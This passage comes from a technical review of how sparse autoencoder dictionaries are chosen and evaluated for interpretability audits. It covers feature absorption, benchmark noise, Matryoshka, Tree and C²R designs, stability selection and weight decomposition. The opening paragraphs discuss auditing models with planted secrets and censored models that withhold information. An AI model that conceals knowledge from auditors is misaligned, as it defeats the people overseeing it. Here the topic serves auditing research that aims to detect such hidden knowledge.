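Planted traits may also be too easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data for the word and gender secrets contained no unrelated conversations. The models' activations reflected their secrets so strongly that methods using the activations worked unrealistically well for the secret word. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat.

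*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that withhold information on politically sensitive topics in China, so nothing had to be planted. The researchers trained the SAEs on general web text and chat, with no extra data on those topics. They also removed sensitive keywords from the text they used to describe the latents, so that the examples wouldn't reveal the answer. Two latents related to protests still fired on a question about how people commemorate June 4, 1989. This is closer to a real audit, although the researchers still knew which subjects to ask about.

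A more direct test of dictionary settings would be to plant a trait in one model, train SAEs on that model at several widths, L0 values and seeds, and count how often auditors find the trait with each SAE. Estimating how complete an inventory is would require many planted traits, because testing with one trait shows only whether a dictionary missed that trait.

### When an auditor reads only the best latent

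In this example with invented numbers, a property is present on 1,000 inputs, and three dictionaries represent it differently. The first has one broad latent. In the second, narrower latents have absorbed part of the broad one, as happened with first letters. The third has ten split latents that never fire together. For simplicity, none of these latents fires when the property is absent.

| Dictionary | Inputs on which the best latent fires | Recall from the best latent | F1 of the best latent | Recall from all relevant latents |
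|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent | 950 | 95% | 0.97 | 95% |
| Broad latent with absorption | 650 | 65% | 0.79 | 98% |
| Ten split latents | 150 | 15% | 0.26 | 97% |

An auditor who inspects only the best latent would miss 50 inputs with the first dictionary, 350 with the second and 850 with the third. The first dictionary would score highest on coverage and the third lowest. The first would score lowest on board reconstruction, because that metric combines every relevant latent and the other two dictionaries miss slightly fewer inputs in total.

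In chess, the labels show which latents to combine. An auditor of a language model has to find these latents, but doesn't need a complete list of properties to notice that some latents are missing. Ten inputs known to contain the property would usually be enough, provided the auditor chooses them without looking at the latent's activations. If the inputs are a random sample, the broad latent in the first dictionary has a 60% chance of firing on all ten. The best latent in the second dictionary has a 1.3% chance, and the best of the split latents has almost none.

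## Attempts to find one right setting or to do without it

Testing a latent on known examples can reveal its gaps, but researchers still have to choose a dictionary first. They have tried choosing by benchmark scores or by how compactly a dictionary describes the activations. Other methods train one dictionary at several settings at once, keep only features that recur across dictionaries, or split up a model's weights instead of its activations.

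### Choosing by benchmark score

SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025, comes with more than 200 dictionaries covering seven SAE designs, three widths and six sparsity levels. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but also caused the extra absorption described earlier. An auditor who mainly wants readable labels would therefore choose a wide dictionary, while one who wants latents that work as detectors might choose a narrower one.

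Small differences in score may also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the test. Chanin then used the spread to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
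| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man, and checks whether removing the latents for gender corrects the classifier. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse, and Chanin recommends using neither test.

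For a comparison much like the one a trainer makes when choosing a setting, the audit also included four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels. Chanin trained each with three random seeds. On many of the tests, including probing with one latent on five datasets, a different SAE scored best with each seed. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly separated the four SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 for these four. The benchmark can be used to tell some designs apart, but it is a poor guide to fine adjustments.

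Even when the true features are known, the best L0 depends on whether the auditor cares more about recovering their directions or detecting when they are active. On simulated data, Chanin scored how closely the decoder columns matched the true directions and, separately, how accurately the latents fired. The two scores peaked at different values of L0.

### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that describes the activations most briefly at a given accuracy. Imagine sending the activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each input, the message has to name the active latents and give their values. Naming one of n latents takes log₂ n bits, so if each value takes b bits, the message length is about

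L0 × (log₂ n + b)

Judged by L0 alone, a wider dictionary looks better whenever it lowers L0. Message length also includes the bits needed to identify each active latent, which increase with dictionary size. With b = 7, an active latent takes 19 bits in a dictionary of 4,096 and 23 bits in one of 65,536. At equal reconstruction quality, the wider dictionary therefore gives a shorter message only if it uses at least 17.4% fewer active latents.

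On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the method favoured latents for substantial pen strokes over latents for tiny fragments or whole memorised digits.

The result can depend on how the message is encoded. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the formula gives 2 × log₂ 6, or 5.2 bits, for naming two of the six separate latents. Naming one of the nine combinations takes log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, so a single latent for "blue square" seems better. But a more efficient code would use the fact that one active latent is always a colour and the other always a shape. Naming one of three colours and one of three shapes also takes 3.2 bits, so the combined latents would no longer have an advantage.

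The method is also limited in practice because message lengths are comparable only at the same reconstruction error. The trainer has to decide how much error to accept, then train SAEs at many widths and sparsity levels to find the shortest message. Accepting more error allows a lower L0, and at a low L0 blended latents reconstruct better than the true features do. The trainer therefore still has to guess a setting, now the error tolerance instead of L0. The decoder-similarity score doesn't require an error tolerance, but its curve can be too flat to identify a single L0.

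### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs avoid choosing a single width by training several nested dictionaries together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, who introduced the design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefix sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < n. The reconstruction loss is

‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(n)‖²

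where x̂(m) uses only the first m latents. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without help from later ones, which encourages them to represent broad, common features.

This discourages absorption when the broad latent comes early in the dictionary and the narrow one late. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first prefix and the latent for "short" is not. If a share δ of the S direction moves into the "short" latent, the full dictionary can still reconstruct the word perfectly. But the first prefix lacks that share, which adds δ² to its squared error every time "short" occurs, a penalty that an ordinary SAE doesn't have. The protection is weaker when both latents are in the same prefixes, because the narrow latent can supply the missing share in each of them.

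However, a small prefix is itself a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries mix correlated features. Suppose a parent feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on another 10%, and the first prefix has a latent only for the parent. The earlier hedging formula gives tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1/0.2 = 1. On its own, the first prefix would push the parent latent to contain 0.41 times as much of the child as of the parent. The larger prefixes counteract this, but the trainer has to decide how much weight to give each prefix.

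The trainer also has to choose the number and size of the prefixes, and Chanin's experiment suggests that a benchmark may not reveal the best number. Training also takes more compute because it requires computing several reconstructions.

### One dictionary for several values of k

HierarchicalTopK, the method in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), trains one autoencoder to work at several sparsity levels rather than several widths. For each input, its training loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the most active latent, the two most active, and so on up to k. An auditor can later lower k without retraining.

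Computing every eighth of these reconstructions worked as well as computing them all, but computing only every 64th made reconstruction clearly worse when fewer than 128 latents were active. Lowering k after training SAEs with k = 128 made latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000 more common, but the increase was slower than in a BatchTopK SAE.

HierarchicalTopK had more stable latents than TopK in the experiment with 96 training runs, but its loss does not protect against absorption. When an input contains a parent feature and its child, each with strength 1 and its own latent, using only the strongest latent leaves a squared error of 1. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction, that latent alone reconstructs the input perfectly. The loss terms for very small k therefore favour absorption. A Matryoshka prefix behaves differently because it contains the same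 latents for every input, whereas the strongest latents change with the input.

### Penalising similar neighbours

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep the usual SAE design and add a penalty on latents with similar directions. For each latent i, the method finds the latent j whose decoder column is most similar and calculates

ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

ρ is the cosine similarity of the two columns, or zero if that is negative. The length ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a batch. Training adds the average of this quantity over all latents to the loss.

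The argument for using these lengths is that they can reverse the incentive for absorption. Suppose that in one batch the parent feature occurs alone on 20 inputs and with its child on 10, always at strength 1. Without absorption, the lengths are √30 and √10, which total 8.64. With full absorption, both lengths are √20, and the total rises to 8.94. The sum of the activations, which an L1 penalty would use, instead falls from 40 to 34.

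But the total length is lowest, at 8.26, when 41% of the parent's direction has moved into the child latent, so the lengths alone would still favour partial absorption. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is conditional, and found that the condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in their trained SAEs.

In this example, the penalty depends mostly on the factor ρ². If the parent and child directions are perpendicular, both ρ and the penalty are zero without absorption. With full absorption, ρ² is ½ and the penalty is about 4.5. This helps explain why OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises only the similarity of decoder columns, achieves much of the same improvement.

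The researchers trained each design with five seeds on Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents and k = 100. Neighbour similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder column and the closest other column. The prediction score is 1 if the model's predictions stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Design | Absorption rate | Neighbour similarity | Prediction score |
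|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

C²R cut absorption by about two-thirds without harming the predictions. Its lead over OrtSAE is less certain, because the reported ranges for their absorption rates overlap. Low neighbour similarity is also weak evidence of better features, since the loss penalises similarity directly. If the model itself gives related features overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues found for "December" and "Christmas", the penalty could push correct latents apart, a risk that Jin and colleagues recognise.

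Matryoshka had by far the lowest absorption. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because Matryoshka reconstructs less well, but Matryoshka's shortfall from a perfect prediction score is only about 6% larger than BatchTopK's. An auditor who needs reliable broad latents might accept that difference.

C²R also reduced the average number of latents per letter from 1.10 to 1.04, though there was little splitting to remove. It improved the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin's audit makes those gains hard to interpret. It also adds a setting, the weight of its penalty. The researchers tried five weights and chose the largest that did not damage reconstruction.

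### Latents arranged in a tree

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level can have one assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it cannot replace its parent, because silencing the parent would also silence "short". Dorrell's analysis suggests that a rule is needed because an L1 penalty alone would not keep both latents in this arrangement.

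The loss adds a reconstruction error for each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method also moves dead children to parents whose inputs still have high reconstruction error.

Two latents can fire together in the pattern expected of a parent and child without being related. In one SAE, a latent for expressions of time also fired weakly on political words, so a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also train a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and count the pair as a hierarchy only if both latents' decoder columns are among the five closest to the probe's direction.

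On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, Tree SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, and about the same amount as Matryoshka SAEs. They reconstructed activations better than either, and more of their parent and child pairs passed the new test. This last result is partly due to the training loss, which encourages both latents in a pair to point towards the child's concept.

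The tree also left many latents dead. In a trial with an auxiliary loss at every level, moving children during training left almost no latents dead, compared with 8% of one level when the children stayed in place. For the main results, however, Cao and colleagues used the auxiliary loss only at the top level. This improved reconstruction but left more latents dead, so a single Tree SAE may not have both the better reconstruction and so few dead latents.

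A tree is also a restrictive model of how concepts relate. The word "short" begins with S, but it also describes size. If a latent for "short" has only one parent, the tree can protect only that parent from absorption, and the latent could still absorb the other broader latent. The trainer must choose the number of levels, the number of latents in each and how many can fire. Cao and colleagues took the number that can fire from trained Matryoshka SAEs.

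### Keeping what recurs in regression

Statisticians have a method for selecting variables without relying on one penalty. In *Stability Selection* (2010), Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann consider regressions with many candidate variables, most of them irrelevant. With the Lasso, the number of selected variables depends on the penalty, and the best penalty is hard to know. Their procedure is:

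1. Draw a random half of the data.
2. Fit the regression over a range of penalties and record every variable selected at each one.
3. Repeat with many other random halves.
4. Keep the variables that, at some penalty in the range, appear in at least a share t of the fits.

Let p be the number of candidate variables and q the average number selected from one half of the data across the whole range of penalties. If t is above ½, the expected number of irrelevant variables kept is at most

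q²/((2t − 1)p)

With q = 20, p = 1,000 and t = 0.9, the upper bound is 400/800, or 0.5. On average, at most one irrelevant variable would end up in the final list for every two runs of the method.

If an irrelevant variable is no more likely to be selected than a variable picked at random, its chance of selection in one half of the data is at most 20/1,000, or 0.02, and its chance of selection in both of two separate halves is at most 0.02², or 0.0004. A variable selected in 90% of halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of such pairs. Since an irrelevant variable is selected in both halves of at most 0.04% of pairs on average, the probability that it reaches 80% is at most 0.0004/0.8, or 0.0005. Multiplying by the 1,000 candidates gives an expected number of selected irrelevant variables of at most 0.5.

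The trainer still has to choose the range of penalties, which determines q. A range that lets in 40 variables instead of 20 would raise the bound to 2. But the trainer can limit the range based on how many false selections to tolerate, without finding the one correct penalty.

To derive the bound, Meinshausen and Bühlmann also assume that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected and that the original method does at least as well as random guessing. An irrelevant variable that is strongly correlated with a relevant one may break the first assumption, because the regression may select it repeatedly.

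### Why the bound does not cover learned latents

In regression, the candidate variables are the same in every fit, but each SAE learns its own directions. To say that a latent recurs across SAEs, researchers have to choose a similarity threshold, and that choice affects how many latents count as recurring.

The bound also needs a value for p, but there is no sensible one, so the bound gives no information about the latents. If p is the size of the dictionary, every run selects the whole dictionary, so q equals p. The bound then becomes p/(2t − 1), which is larger than the dictionary. If p counts all the directions a latent could have learned, it has no limit and the bound falls to zero.

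It is also unclear what would count as a false selection. In regression, an irrelevant variable adds nothing once the relevant ones are known, but a "blue square" latent helps reconstruct the activations even if the model represents colour and shape separately. Such errors can also recur in every run, because the loss and the correlations in the data stay the same. Repeated runs can remove accidents of the random seed but make a systematic error look well established. The pooled stable dictionaries described earlier have this weakness too.

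The method could work if an auditor froze one dictionary, so that the candidate latents were the same in every fit, and tested which of them predict a labelled behaviour. But the result would apply only to that dictionary's latents, and many of them are correlated, which makes the method's assumptions less plausible.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar idea to Gemma 2 2B. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents seven times. After each run, they estimated how much each latent in the smallest prefix affected the model's next-token predictions and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They copied the encoder rows of these latents into the next run and froze them, while everything else was trained from scratch. The last two selections shared 197 latents, about 0.3%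 of the dictionary.

When random directions replaced these 197, they almost stopped firing during training, so the selected directions were useful. But each run received the selected directions from the previous one, so their survival does not show that training would find them again independently. In shorter trials, few latents survived from run to run when k was between 20 and 80, and training could collapse at k = 640. The researchers chose k = 320, and a different sparsity level might have produced a different core.

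### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) break up a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its activations, by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices. Each of these components responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

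A second network estimates how much each component matters on each token, from 0 for unneeded to 1 for needed. Training favours having few needed components and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unneeded ones are partly or fully removed, in any combination. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser has chosen to change the output as much as possible.

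The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their main run allowed 38,912 components, and they repeated it with half, twice and four times as many. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 components were active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same.

Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, served as a comparison. Nearly all their latents were live at dictionary sizes of about 4,000 and 32,000, so the number of live latents grew with dictionary size.

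Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to the removal test. Suppose a method splits one mechanism into four copies and marks each as needed on a quarter of the relevant inputs. An SAE or transcoder can do this without penalty, because the three unneeded copies are off. In the weight decomposition, unneeded components must also be harmless when left partly on. If the three spare copies respond to the same input and are half on, the output is 2.5 times too large, so the split fails the test even though it works when only the needed copy is active.

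The steady count is encouraging, but even the smallest run allowed 19,456 components, far more than it used. In a linear variational model, extra capacity also leaves the number of surviving latents unchanged, but the weight of the penalty affects it. These runs varied only the number of available components, so they do not show how the live count depends on the strength of the penalties. The count also depends on the definition of "live", and with a cut-off based on average importance, the main run had about 10,000 live components.

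A steady count also doesn't mean that each run finds the same components. The researchers matched the output directions of components and latents between runs of different sizes. Of the live latents in a small transcoder, 57% had more than one match in a larger one, which is good evidence of splitting. Only 2.7% of the components in the smallest weight decomposition had more than one match in the largest, but components with no match at all also lower that percentage, and there seem to be many of them. Between weight decompositions that differed only in their random seed, the closest directions had an average similarity of about 0.5. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 when each latent wrote to a single layer and 0.61 when it could write to several. When trained on the model's final output, as the weight decomposition is, they scored 0.44 and 0.35 respectively. Bushnaq and colleagues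 suggest that many different decompositions might be equally faithful to the network.

The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. When the researchers kept only the components with an importance above zero, an average of 205 per token, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its original training. The model is also very small for a language model, at 67 million parameters, so nobody yet knows whether the number of live components would stay steady in the kind of model an auditor would examine.

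The most serious problem is with the removal test, on which the explanation for the steady count depends. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful ways to remove components that the method had marked as unneeded. The KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some supposedly unneeded components can therefore change the output drastically when removed in certain combinations. The researchers think that requiring complete resistance to such searches may be too strict, because a search can find harmful effects that depend on tiny interactions that rarely matter in practice. They do not yet know how much resistance is enough.
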